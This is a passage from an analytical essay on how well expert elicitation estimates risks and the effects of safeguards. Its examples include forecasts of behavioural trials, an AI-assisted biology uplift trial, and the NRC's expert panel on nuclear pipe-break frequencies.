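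This weakens the case for using short-run questions to decide whom to believe about the long run, though it does not show that the long-run estimates are wrong. The evidence is limited because there were only 38 questions and some shared causes. For instance, faster AI progress than expected hurt forecasters' accuracy on several questions at once. A modest correlation could therefore have gone unnoticed, and the next large group of questions will not have answers until 2030.

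### From seed questions to small probabilities

The 49 Classical Model studies covered subjects such as volcanic eruptions, errors by flight crews, cast-iron gas pipes, and grants to enrol children in health insurance. Their seed questions asked about measurable quantities, whereas the residual risk of a catastrophe is a probability, often very small, that may depend on safeguards that do not exist yet. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that analysts rarely get to observe even the ordinary quantities their studies set out to estimate.

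Waiting to see whether a safeguard against a rare catastrophe works would take centuries. Suppose a catastrophe has a yearly probability of 1.5%, and a country installs a safeguard. Supporters say it cuts the probability to 0.4%, and sceptics say it does nothing. Suppose also that the years are independent and an observer starts with even odds on the two views. Each year with a catastrophe multiplies the odds in favour of the sceptics' view by 0.015/0.004 = 3.75, and each year without one multiplies the odds in favour of the supporters' view by 0.996/0.985, or about 1.011.

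Taking logarithms turns these multiplications into sums, so the observer can work out the average gain per year. If the sceptics are right, the logarithm of the odds moves in their favour each year by an average of

0.015 × ln(0.015/0.004) + 0.985 × ln(0.985/0.996) ≈ 0.0089

Odds of 20 to 1 have a logarithm of about 3.0, so reaching them takes about 3.0/0.0089, or roughly 340 years. If the supporters are right, the average yearly gain in their favour is

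0.004 × ln(0.004/0.015) + 0.996 × ln(0.996/0.985) ≈ 0.0058

and reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about 520 years. Because these are averages, the record may still mislead. If the sceptics are right, there is still more than a one-in-ten chance after 340 years that the record will favour the supporters. After ten quiet years, the odds will have moved only from even to about 1.12 to 1.

A hundred similar, independent factories would give 340 factory-years of experience in under four years, but there is only one world to observe for a global catastrophe.

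The same calculation gives the number of seed questions needed to test small probabilities. Suppose events that an expert rates at 1 in 1,000 really happen 1 time in 100. An analyst would need about 210 independent questions about such events to show this at expected odds of 20 to 1. If the expert's figure were right, confirming it against the alternative of 1 in 100 at the same odds would take about 440. Cooke reports that panels answer 14 seed questions on average, and these usually test only the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. An expert whose 5th and 95th percentiles are well calibrated can therefore pass the test and still be wrong by a factor of ten about 1-in-1,000 events.

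### How the answer format changes small probabilities

The way an analyst asks for a small probability matters even more when nobody can check the answer. For the research in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates. When asked for a percentage, the graduates gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

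In a follow-up survey, the researchers asked people from the same sample to complete the phrase "1 in X", after showing them examples such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn baby will become US president. The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. The median for extinction is 750,000 times lower than 5%.

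The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it is unclear which mattered more. Experts with settled views would probably change their estimates less than the public, but nobody knows by how much. In three other experiments on unlikely hazards, people's estimates depended strongly on whether they answered as "1 in x" or as "x in 100,000". Showing them other risks for comparison did not remove the effect, but it tended to reduce gross overestimates of rare events.

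People tend to overestimate the probability of rare events and to avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes one possible cause, an end-of-scale effect. When the true probability is close to zero, estimates can be too high by much more than they can be too low, so the average estimate is too high.

This kind of error could make a good safeguard look far less effective than it is. In the earlier model, people recall cases and misclassify 5% of them. If a safeguard cut a risk from 1% to 0.01%, their average estimates would be 5.9% without the safeguard and 5.0% with it. The safeguard would remove 99% of the risk, but the estimates would imply a reduction of about 15%.

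## How well experts predict the effect of an intervention

The effect of a mitigation is the difference between inherent and residual risk. An expert who gives good ranges for seed questions may still misjudge that difference. Forecasts of randomised trials test more directly whether experts can predict an intervention's effect. Researchers describe a planned trial to experts, who state the effect they expect before anyone knows the result. Some people are then randomly assigned to receive the intervention and others to go without it, and researchers compare the forecasts with the difference in outcomes between the two groups.

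This design avoids two problems with conditional forecasts. One group gets the measure and the other does not, so researchers can score forecasts for both conditions. Random assignment also removes the link between protection and danger that arises when governments adopt protection because they are worried.

Manifund's *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, an appeal for research funding, distinguishes forecasts of what the world will look like from forecasts of the difference an action will make. Being right about the first does not guarantee being right about the second. *Predicting Social Science Results* (Evans, Imai and Toussaert, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers gave "lost" wallets to strangers and counted how many people returned them. Economists predicted that people would return 69% of wallets without money and 66% of wallets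 with $94. The actual rates were 39% and 66%. The economists were exactly right about the wallets with money, but they expected the money to lower the return rate by 3 percentage points, and it raised the rate by 27.

### Many treatments in one task

In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked academic experts to forecast the results of 15 treatments in a single task. Participants alternated between the "a" and "b" keys for ten minutes and scored a point for each pair. The treatments varied the incentive, for example by delaying the payment or sending it to charity. Before forecasting, 213 economists saw the results for no payment and for two rates of pay.

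The average forecast came close to the results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Academic rank, citations and field did not predict accuracy. The experts predicted the size of the results more accurately than non-experts did, but were no better at ranking the treatments.

Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, compared the same forecasts with a straight line drawn between the three results that the economists had seen. The line assumes that people respond only to the expected payment per point, and individual economists predicted no better than the line. They also overestimated psychological effects. A two-week delay in payment cut scores by 25 points out of about 2,000, while the economists predicted a cut of 71. The two studies are compatible because Bowen scored individual forecasts, while the strongest result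 in DellaVigna and Pope's study is for the average forecast.

### Gym visits, flu jabs and nudge units

*A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) defines a megastudy as a field experiment that tests many treatments at once in one large sample. In 2021 Duckworth, Milkman and their colleagues published one with 61,293 members of an American gym chain. Over four weeks it tested 53 ways of encouraging people to exercise. The most successful, which paid members about 9 cents extra for coming back after a missed workout, added 0.4 visits a week.

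Professors, practitioners and others had forecast the treatments' effects. According to Shaywitz (2022), in *Beware of the Expert Fallacy, But Don’t Fall Into The Cynicism Trap*, their forecasts were 9.1 times too optimistic and had no robust correlation with the results, so they were no use for ranking the treatments either.

Bowen reanalysed the practitioners' forecasts along with two other sets. One was about 22 text messages that encouraged Walmart customers to get a flu vaccine. The other was about 126 trials by two American "nudge units", teams that apply behavioural science to public policy. The typical errors below are the square roots of Bowen's mean squared errors, so a few very inaccurate forecasts can raise them.

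| Trials and forecasters | Average forecast | Average result | Typical error of one expert | Typical error of predicting no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym, 90 practitioners | 2.5 extra visits a week | about 0.17 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| Flu texts, 24 academics | 4.5 more vaccinated per 100 | 2.1 | 8.0 | 2.2 |
| Nudge units, 237 behavioural scientists | 5.0 percentage points | 1.6 | 7.4 | 2.7 |

In all three cases, someone who always predicted no effect would have had a smaller error than the experts, even though all the flu messages worked.

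Averaging these forecasts would not have corrected them, because the experts shared much of their error. The average overestimates were 2.3 visits, 2.4 vaccinations and 3.4 percentage points. Each is larger than the typical error from predicting no effect, though for the flu texts the difference is too small to mean much. Experience helped only a little, if at all. Behavioural scientists who had run more than five trials still overestimated the nudge units' results by 2.2 percentage points.

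The economists in the key-pressing study may have done better because they had already seen three results from the same task. Medical research offers some support for this. *The role of research ethics committees in addressing optimism* compares the effects that researchers assumed when planning trials with the effects they found. Researchers who relied on expert opinion overestimated the effect substantially, while those who relied on pilot data overestimated it little or not at all.

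### When experts see a pilot and ignore it

Pilot results help only if experts use them. In *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial* (2023), Ahrenshop, Golden and colleagues recruited 280 academics and policy staff to forecast the results of a trial in Pakistan. Politicians recorded telephone messages for their constituents, and some messages included a question that people could answer by pressing a key. The researchers then measured whether the messages improved people's opinions of the politician and the government.

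The experts expected improvements of 0.05 to 0.10 standard deviations. The actual effects lay between −0.02 and 0.02, so the forecasts were often more than five times too large, though small in absolute terms. The experts also misjudged compliance. They underestimated how many households would pick up the phone (49% forecast, 73% actual) and overestimated how many of those would answer the question (51% forecast, 24% actual).

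Before they forecast compliance, some of the experts learned that a pilot had found no significant effects. Among experts unfamiliar with the subject, those who knew about the pilot forecast a response rate to the question 16 points lower than those who didn't. Knowing about the pilot made no difference to the forecasts of experts who called themselves familiar with the subject. An expert panel on a safeguard would normally consist of people who know the subject well, and this result suggests that they may be less likely than others to lower their forecasts after discouraging evidence.

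### Larger collections of forecasts

DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts from a public prediction platform, covering 100 projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters again overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be larger. Expertise in the field did not improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

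Long-run effects seem harder to forecast. Experienced forecasters, academics and lay people made nearly 26,000 forecasts for seven trials that followed participants for at least five years. The experienced forecasters did best on the main measure, but neither they nor the academics consistently beat simple benchmarks.

A regulator choosing between two safeguards only needs to know which works better. In *Policy choice and the wisdom of crowds*, Otis tested whether experts can judge this, using 863 academic experts and seven large trials. Individual experts picked the better of two policies 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Evans and colleagues reviewed 104 papers on forecasts of research results and found that some ways of combining forecasts beat chance at this task. Experts can therefore rank interventions better than chance, but one expert's ranking is weak evidence.

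*Comparator Event Rates, Baseline Activity, and Operational Selection Pressure* cites a review of cardiovascular trials in which planners had overestimated the rate of events in the untreated group in 61% of trials and the effect of treatment in 82%. Suppose planners expect 10% of untreated patients to have a heart attack and the treatment to halve that, leaving 5%. If the untreated rate is really 8% and the treatment prevents a quarter of the attacks, 6% remains, so the planners have overestimated the inherent risk but underestimated the residual risk. The estimates in the review may not reflect only what planners believed, however, because a trial needs fewer patients if its planners assume a large effect.

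Language models now make such forecasts too. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the plans of economics trials whose results came out after the models' training data ended. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. Its mean squared error was about half that of predicting no effect, a rule that had been more accurate than Bowen's experts. No experts answered Vivalt's questions, so the comparison between models and experts is indirect. *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) warns that models may exaggerate effects even when they identify the main ones, and that most of the evidence so far comes from online experiments with text or from correlations pooled over many studies.

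### Correcting for optimism

Bowen suggests several reasons why experts overestimate effects. Asking about a treatment draws their attention to it and away from everything else that affects behaviour, such as work, weather and mood. People who doubt that such measures work may not enter the profession. Journals also favour large effects, so experts read mostly about successes. Ahrenshop and colleagues doubt this last explanation for randomised trials, because between a third and a half of the trials in the leading political science journals report no significant main effect.

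Whatever the cause, an analyst can correct for overestimates by shrinking the forecasts. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend this, and also recommend giving more weight to forecasters who have been accurate before. Suppose a panel expects a measure to remove 60% of a 1% risk, which would leave 0.4%. The nudge-unit forecasts were about three times too large, and dividing the panel's expected effect by three raises the estimate of residual risk to 0.8%. The right divisor is hard to choose because it varies widely. It would have been about 15 for the gym practitioners and about 2 for the flu texts.

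The way the analyst asks the question may add to experts' optimism. Imas, Jung and Saccardo found that people who considered several alternatives together predicted much larger responses than people who considered only one, and that the predictions made from one alternative were more accurate. Surveys on mitigations usually ask the same experts for the risk with and without them, which encourages experts to give a large difference. An analyst could put each question to a different half of the panel, but experts on rare risks often disagree by factors of hundreds, so chance differences between the halves could be much larger than the effect of the mitigations.

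### Novices, language models and a laboratory

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts about safeguards against AI-assisted epidemics, but nobody can yet check most of their answers. The institute got a related question with a known answer from a trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. The intervention in that trial was access to language models, which might make people more capable of doing harm, so the trial tests judgements about a hazard rather than a mitigation.

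Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and half could also use the leading language models of mid-2025, without the filters that block dangerous requests. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which 4 of the 77 people with language models did, compared with 5 of the 76 without.

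Thirty superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted the results before they were known. The table gives their median forecasts, taken from *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by Parry, Williams and colleagues. The last column divides the second figure by the first.

| | Success with internet only | Success with language models | Ratio |
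|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters predicted both success rates most accurately, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. The groups were small, and none of the differences that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant.

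The superforecasters were more accurate almost entirely because they better predicted how novices would do without language models. Perhaps virologists underestimate how hard their routine work is for a beginner. The two groups hardly differed on the effect of the models, which the superforecasters expected to add 8 percentage points and the virologists 10, and the virologists' predicted ratio was closer to the result. An analyst who already knew the baseline and needed only the effect would have had little reason to prefer the superforecasters.

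The trial is stronger evidence against the forecast success rates than against the forecast ratio. A 27% success rate would have meant about 21 successes among the people with language models, but only four succeeded. The two groups had only nine successes in total, so the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, and the models could still have doubled the chance of success. When Hong and colleagues later pooled all five tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

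Parry and colleagues also asked for the probability that in 2028 a human-caused outbreak, accidental or deliberate, would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. Forecasters who had predicted the trial most accurately gave a median of 0.18%, so accuracy on the trial made little difference to estimates of outbreak risk.

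Three months later, 65 of the 77 saw the results and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their outbreak forecast, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range of answers narrowed considerably. Parry and colleagues take this as a sign that information builds consensus, but the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the results, so some may have moved towards the group.

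The forecasters treated laboratory skill as only one of several obstacles to an outbreak. If a repeat of the trial with newer models found success rates of 25% with language models and 5% without, their median outbreak forecast would be 0.7%. A fivefold gain in skill would roughly double the risk. They expected a much lower success rate, with a median of 7% for a trial in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. Those figures may be too low, since forecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament underestimated progress in AI.

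### Rare harms, adversaries and combined measures

Trials can measure effects only on events that happen often enough to count. Let p₀ be the risk without a measure and p₁ the risk with it. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, each group needs about

7.84 × (p₀ + p₁) / (p₀ − p₁)²

people. If the measure halves a risk of 1 in 10,000, that is about 470,000 people in each group, or 940,000 altogether. The Walmart trial had nearly 700,000.

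Most of the measures in these trials also had small effects, whereas engineers rely on safeguards that remove nearly all of a risk. Trials of nudges therefore don't show whether experts can distinguish a safeguard that removes 90% of a risk from one that removes 99%. An expert who mistakes the first for the second overestimates the safeguard's effect by a tenth but underestimates the remaining risk tenfold.

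Nobody at the gym was trying to defeat the programme, but a thief who meets a better lock looks for another way in. A trial can exaggerate a measure's effect on people who adapt like this. If researchers fit alarms in half the houses on a street, burglars may move to the other half. The trial will then show a large difference between the groups, although the number of burglaries has not changed. An expert who correctly predicted that difference would still be wrong about the effect of fitting alarms everywhere. Duckworth and Milkman acknowledge that researchers can randomise messages and incentives more easily than laws and policies. Megastudies so far have also mostly followed people for no more than two months.

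Residual risk usually depends on several measures at once, but the gym and flu trials compared each programme with a control group. Two measures that each halve a risk leave a quarter of it if they work independently. If both stop the same half of the accidents, half the risk remains. If they stop different halves, no risk remains. Separate trials of the two measures would give the same results in all three cases. Researchers could tell the cases apart by adding a group that receives both measures, and experts could forecast that group's result too.

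## Nuclear safety: elicited failure rates and operating experience

Nuclear engineers can compare elicited failure rates with long records of cracked pipes, small leaks and operator errors, although they can't randomly assign reactors to have emergency cooling or go without it. Their most thorough elicitation concerns the pipes that carry cooling water to and from the reactor core. If a large one breaks, the core loses water and will overheat unless emergency pumps replace the water. The frequency of such breaks is a residual risk after the pipes have been inspected and repaired, but an inherent risk before emergency cooling is taken into account.

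### Estimates before the panel

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400) made the first systematic estimate of how often reactor pipes break. Reactors had then run for fewer than 200 years in total, so the study relied mainly on data from oil and gas pipelines, where construction machinery and rust cause many of the failures. It estimated one large break in about 3,300 reactor-years. NUREG-1150, a 1990 study of severe accidents at five American plants, used expert judgement for other inputs, but for pipe breaks it only updated the WASH-1400 figures to account for the years that had passed without a break.

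A 1999 study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) instead counted leaks and multiplied their rate by the chance that a leaking pipe goes on to break, which it took to be 2.5 divided by the pipe's diameter in millimetres. For pressurised-water reactors, the most common type, this gave one large break in about 280,000 reactor-years, a rate about 80 times lower than in WASH-1400. NRC's *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (2008) notes that some pipes break without leaking first. For example, an 18-inch pipe at the Surry plant in Virginia broke in 1986 because its steel had worn, and hydrogen explosions burst pipes at Hamaoka in Japan and Brunsbüttel in Germany.

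The 1999 study also required a judgment about how much mitigations had reduced the leak rate. In the late 1970s, inspectors began to find widespread cracks in the stainless steel pipes of boiling-water reactors, the other main type. The cracks ran between the grains of the metal near welds. Operators responded by adding hydrogen to the water, laying extra weld metal over damaged joints, replacing pipes with more resistant steel, and inspecting more often. The study divided the leak rate for these reactors by 20 to account for the combined effect of these measures.

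A single factor could not describe the effect at every plant, because some plants had taken one measure and others several. It was clear from the records that the measures had worked overall, but not how much each had contributed. Even the size of the combined effect was uncertain. William Galyean, an engineer who later sat on the NRC panel, found that cracking had been about 60 times as frequent before 1985 as after. That ratio may overstate the effect of the measures, because when inspectors start looking for a new kind of crack, they find within a few years cracks that have been growing for many, which raises the "before" figure.

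Analysts can isolate a single measure in a computer model by leaving it out. David Harris, another member of the panel, did this for the extra weld metal. In his model, breaks in a 12-inch pipe were about seven times as frequent after 40 years without it as with it. For inspection, two other panellists reached very different results:

- Bengt Lydell found that a good inspection programme cut the frequency of small breaks in one set of boiling-water pipes by a little under half after 25 years. Weekly walks round the plant to look for leaks cut it about a hundredfold.
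- Vic Chapman found that three inspections in the first 30 years cut a weld's chance of failing within 60 years to a twentieth. Two more inspections brought it down only to about 1/28.

They had modelled different pipes, and Chapman assumed that no new cracks would form, so both could be right. But an analyst who asked them only how much inspection helps might have heard a factor of two from one and 20 from the other.

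### Twelve panellists and five base cases

Designers of emergency cooling systems have to plan for the sudden, complete rupture of a plant's largest pipe. To decide whether it could safely relax that rule, the NRC needed to know how the frequency of breaks falls as their size increases. It could not work this out by counting past breaks, because no medium or large break had ever happened.

The agency first ran a pilot with its own staff. The answers were worse because nobody had talked the participants through the questionnaire, and many found it too hard to project 35 years ahead in one step. For the main study, the agency chose 12 people from a pool of 55. They worked for regulators, manufacturers, laboratories and consultancies in the United States and Europe, and each had at least 25 years' experience. The panel first met in February 2003. Each member later spent a day explaining their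 answers to an interviewing team, revised them at home, and could change them again after a group discussion. The results appeared in 2008 as NUREG-1829.

To give everyone a starting point, the panel defined five "base cases", each a particular pipe with a particular kind of damage. Four members calculated how often each pipe would break. Galyean and Lydell worked from operating records, while Harris and Chapman used models of how cracks grow. The table gives three of the base cases, for breaks that leak more than 100 gallons a minute.

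| Breaks per million plant-years | Galyean | Lydell | Harris | Chapman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main pipe from a pressurised-water reactor | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.032 | 0.000018 |
| Nozzle of an emergency water line | 2.3 | 16 | 62 | 0.0000067 |
| Recirculation pipes of a boiling-water reactor | 53 | 9.5 | 9,200 | – |

For the nozzle, Harris's figure is about nine million times Chapman's. Harris assumed that the metal sleeve protecting the nozzle from sudden temperature changes had failed, as it usually has when inspectors find cracks at the nozzle, while Chapman assumed it was intact. When Harris tried an intact sleeve, the gap shrank to a factor of about 1,000. For the recirculation pipes, Harris followed the written definition, which included only one special measure against cracking, extra weld metal after 20 years. Galyean and Lydell used the cracking rates recorded after plants had introduced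 the whole range of measures, and got much lower figures.

These four specialists had agreed the definitions in writing and met regularly, but their risk estimates still assumed different mitigations. A panel given only a sentence about "current safeguards" will probably do worse. Here, the other panellists could see the difference and choose which calculation to trust because the four had to present their assumptions to them.

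Most chose the ones based on records. Those are less empirical than they sound, at least for large breaks. Galyean started from a record of no pipe breaks in 2,647 reactor-years, which his statistical method treated as half a break. He divided this half break among the pipes according to their recorded cracks and leaks, then assumed that breaks became about three times rarer with each step up in size.

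### Ratios instead of frequencies

The NRC asked the panellists for relative frequencies rather than absolute ones. Each panellist listed the pipes and kinds of damage that mattered most, picked a base case, and stated how many times as often each other pipe would break. In an example from the report, a panellist judges that the pipes that cool a reactor after shutdown are 100 times as likely as the main pipe to have the smallest kind of break, but only five times as likely to have the second-largest kind.

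The reasoning was that engineers can compare two pipes from experience, whereas nobody has experience of events that happen once in a million years. Brothers (2005), in *Review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of the Draft NUREG Report*, agreed that ratios avoid people's difficulty with very small probabilities. The method's weakness is its dependence on the base-case figure that the ratio multiplies. The panellist's factor of 100 gives one small break in about 14,000 plant-years with Lydell's base case, but one in about 310,000 with Harris's. An error in a base case also affects the estimate of every panellist who used it, so agreement among those panellists is weaker evidence than it appears.

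The table shows the panel's combined estimates for pressurised-water reactors at the time. They cover pipes and other parts that hold the cooling water, such as the thin tubes inside steam generators.

| Break at least this wide | Median: one in | Mean: one in | 95th percentile: one in |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ inch | 260 years | 140 years | 43 years |
| 3 inches | 290,000 years | 63,000 years | 16,000 years |
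| 7 inches | 3.2 million years | 630,000 years | 160,000 years |
| 14 inches | 83 million years | 5 million years | 1.7 million years |
| 31 inches | 830 million years | 34 million years | 12 million years |

Only the first row can be compared with experience. For the smallest breaks in boiling-water reactors, the panel's mean was 0.00065 a year and the operating record up to 2006 gave 0.00055. For burst steam generator tubes, which have happened often enough to estimate a rate, the panel's mean was 0.0037 and the record gave 0.0032. These figures agree well, but most panellists had started from much the same records. The panel departed from the records for other small breaks in pressurised-water reactors, estimating about five times the recorded rate because it expected a newly discovered kind of cracking to make such breaks more common.

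### Overconfidence and averaging

Each panellist gave a middle value and a range meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true value. In a training exercise, panellists and NRC staff had given such ranges for questions about the health of older American men. The ranges contained the right answer 82% of the time on a question about population, 61% on the rates of various diseases, and about 71% on two sets of questions about ratios between age groups.

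Correcting for overconfidence was difficult because small changes to a range measured in multiples have huge effects. Suppose a panellist's upper limit is ten times the median. If the range has only a 50% chance of containing the truth, and the errors are lognormal, a 90% range would reach about 275 times the median. The mean would rise from between two and three times the median to well over 100 times. The NRC analysts tried a blanket correction of this kind and judged the resulting increases unsupportable. They chose a milder correction, widening only the ranges that were narrower than was typical for the group to the typical width and leaving every median unchanged.

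Brothers doubted that any correction was needed. He thought that people who overrate their knowledge of cataracts and arthritis may be well calibrated about pipes, and that asking for ratios might itself reduce overconfidence. However, most experts in Classical Model studies were poorly calibrated on questions from their own fields. The NRC's correction also judged each expert's ranges against the group's. If all 12 experts' ranges were too narrow, it would have widened the narrowest to match the others and left the panel as a whole overconfident. A few seed questions about crack growth or leak rates would have been a better guide than questions about men's health.

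The choice of average affected the results more than the correction did. The NRC used geometric means, which stayed close to the middle of the panel's estimates. Arithmetic means, or an average of the panellists' whole distributions, gave a much higher mean and 95th percentile. Brothers defended the geometric mean, arguing that an outlier is only one person's opinion and should not decide the result. NUREG-1150 had averaged whole distributions to preserve the uncertainty that comes from differences between experts' views.

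The choice of averaging method could affect what equipment a plant needs. Suppose a regulator requires emergency cooling to cope with any break expected more than once in 100,000 years. Using the means in the table, the limit would be between 3 and 7 inches. If another kind of average made every mean ten times higher, the limit would be between 7 and 14 inches, and the designers would need much more powerful pumps. The NRC declined to recommend one set of figures for every purpose, and its staff considered the results of all the methods when they proposed a new limit.

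### The mitigations the panel took for granted

The estimates are residual risks, and the report describes their conditions in unusual detail. They depend on plants following the codes, carrying out the required inspections and staying within their operating limits. They also depend on the regulator continuing to find and correct plants with poor safety practices, and making sure that ageing does not increase the risk. Another condition is that future operation resembles past operation, so the figures might not hold for a plant that substantially raised its power output. The panel left out counterfeit materials and deliberate violations, except to the extent that past violations had contributed to the recorded failures. It also left out earthquakes, dropped loads and stuck valves, which other studies cover.

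Panellists considered safety culture, meaning the attitudes and habits of managers, staff and regulators. Most expected it to improve slightly. Some thought that breaks could be 10 to 100 times as frequent at a plant with a particularly bad safety culture, and several mentioned Davis-Besse in Ohio, where acid had eaten deep into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC made no adjustment for this, reasoning that problems at individual plants don't affect the average for all plants, and the panel endorsed the decision. Such problems don't change the break frequency at a typical plant, but they can raise the mean. If one plant in 100 had a break frequency 100 times that of the others, the mean would nearly double.

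One of the assumed mitigations did not yet exist. Cracks had recently appeared in nickel alloys in pressurised-water reactors, and many panellists expected the industry to solve the problem within about 15 years, although "effective mitigation has yet to be developed and implemented". There was a precedent in boiling-water reactors, where operators had brought earlier cracking under control within a few years of discovering it. The panel's forecasts for when the average plant would be 40 years old include the expected success of methods that had not yet been developed, so they do not estimate the risk under existing safeguards.

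The panel's forecasts were cautious. For pressurised-water reactors, it expected the smallest breaks to become somewhat rarer over those 15 years and the mean frequency of breaks wider than 7 inches to roughly double. Panellists attributed increases in the frequency of larger breaks mostly to uncertainty about the future and to the chance that a new form of damage would appear.

### The 2025 re-examination

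Two decades later, the regulator needed the figures again, this time for a proposal to let plants use more highly enriched fuel. *Reexamination of NUREG-1829 Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequency Estimates* (Sallaberry, Brust and colleagues, 2025) checked the figures in two ways.

They first recalculated three of the base cases with a modern computer model of crack growth. The results fell within or below the range of the original calculations. For the main pipe of a pressurised-water reactor, however, the highest of the four original figures for small breaks was about 40,000 times the lowest, so almost any plausible answer would have fallen within that range. The new simulations of that pipe produced no breaks, so the researchers could report only an upper bound.

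In the second check, which used operating experience up to mid-2024, the estimated frequency of breaks wider than about 7 inches was at least ten times lower than in NUREG-1829. Sallaberry and colleagues attribute the decrease to mitigation, including treatments that relieve stress in welds, changes in water chemistry, more inspections and more resistant materials.

This sounds like a striking confirmation that the mitigations worked. But there were still no large breaks to count, and the absence of breaks says very little. A hundred reactors running for 20 years would be expected to have about 0.003 breaks wider than 7 inches on the panel's own mean for pressurised-water reactors. The researchers had to infer the frequency of breaks from the frequency of precursors, such as cracks and leaks, and for that they needed the chance that a precursor leads to a break. They got it by dividing the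 panel's break frequency by the old precursor rate. In terms of median values, the calculation was roughly

new break frequency = new precursor rate × (2004 break frequency ÷ 2004 precursor rate)

The new estimate is therefore the old one, scaled by the change in the rate of cracks and leaks. Suppose the panel thought that a pipe would break once in a million years, and inspectors found a crack or leak in it once in 1,000 years. The implied chance that a crack or leak leads to a break is 1 in 1,000. If cracks and leaks then become ten times rarer, the method gives one break in ten million years. But if the true chance was 1 in 10, the pipe would have broken once in 10,000 years under the old conditions and once in 100,000 years under the new ones. Both estimates would be 100 times too low, yet the second would appear to support the first.

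The re-examination overlaps with the 2004 panel in personnel as well as numbers, since Lydell calculated base cases for the panel and co-wrote the re-examination.

The new data do test the change in cracks and leaks, which are precursors of large breaks. The panel had expected little improvement in large breaks. If mitigation caused the decline in cracks and leaks, the panellists were too pessimistic about it, unlike the forecasters who expected too much of gym programmes and flu messages. Large breaks may not have declined in the same proportion, however. Better water chemistry may prevent a crack that would have leaked for months but do nothing to prevent a hydrogen explosion. If breaks without warning make up an appreciable share of the total, a tenfold fall in cracks and leaks will produce less than a tenfold fall in large breaks.

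### Safeguards that depend on people

Many nuclear safeguards work only if someone recognises what is happening and does the right thing in time. Analysts estimate the chance that this person will fail using human reliability analysis (HRA). They break a task into steps and judge how time pressure, training, instruments and procedures affect each one. Much of the analysis depends on expert judgement, but researchers can safely provoke operator errors, unlike pipe breaks.

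In the International HRA Empirical Study, teams of analysts used different methods to predict how crews of licensed operators would cope with simulated accidents in the simulator of the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. The analysts had not seen the results. In one accident, a steam generator tube burst, and the crew had to find and isolate the damaged generator. One of 14 crews took too long in the straightforward version. Seven of the 14 took too long in a harder version, where a broken steam line masked the symptoms and the radiation readings that normally reveal a burst tube were missing.

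The analysts were better at recognising that a task was difficult than at estimating how often crews would fail it. Their probabilities for the same task often differed by a factor of ten or more, and some were much too optimistic about the hardest tasks. The choice of method did not explain all of the variation. In a later study at an American simulator, several teams applied the same method and their answers still differed substantially.

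These experiments are good evidence about hard tasks, where failures are common, but little evidence about the small error probabilities that analysts give to routine ones. If none of 14 crews fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19%, at 95% confidence. To show that it is below 1 in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 crews without a failure. Crews in a simulator also know that something is about to go wrong, unlike a crew on an ordinary night shift.

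The NRC used expert elicitation again for a safeguard with almost no operating history. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, American plants bought portable pumps and diesel generators under a programme called FLEX, so that staff could keep the reactor cool if an earthquake or flood knocked out the installed equipment. The portable equipment might also help in more ordinary accidents, and plants began to claim credit for it in their risk estimates. To judge those claims, the NRC needed to know how likely staff were to fail to move, position, connect or operate the equipment. *Use of Expert Judgment to Support Human Reliability Analysis* (Kichline, Xing and colleagues, 2018) describes how six experts in human reliability, FLEX and plant maintenance identified what makes these tasks different from work in a control room, judged how much each factor matters, and estimated error probabilities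 for a few typical uses.

How often staff fail to carry out a mitigation can change a plant's residual risk a good deal. Suppose a chain of failures would damage the core once in 100,000 years unless staff connect a portable pump. The risk falls to once in a million years if they fail one time in ten, but only to once in 200,000 years if they fail half the time.

The panel sensibly considered extreme external events and ordinary accidents separately, because a portable pump can be harder to use after an extreme event. In an ordinary accident, the crew can drive the pump along a clear road. After an earthquake, the road may be blocked, several reactors may need help at once, and staff may be worried about their families. The event that disables the installed pumps can therefore also hinder use of the portable one, which is a common-cause failure involving people as well as equipment. Drills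 cannot reproduce the conditions after an earthquake, but they can measure how long it takes to fetch and connect a pump, and analysts could base seed questions for future panels on those times.

### Core-damage estimates and the world record

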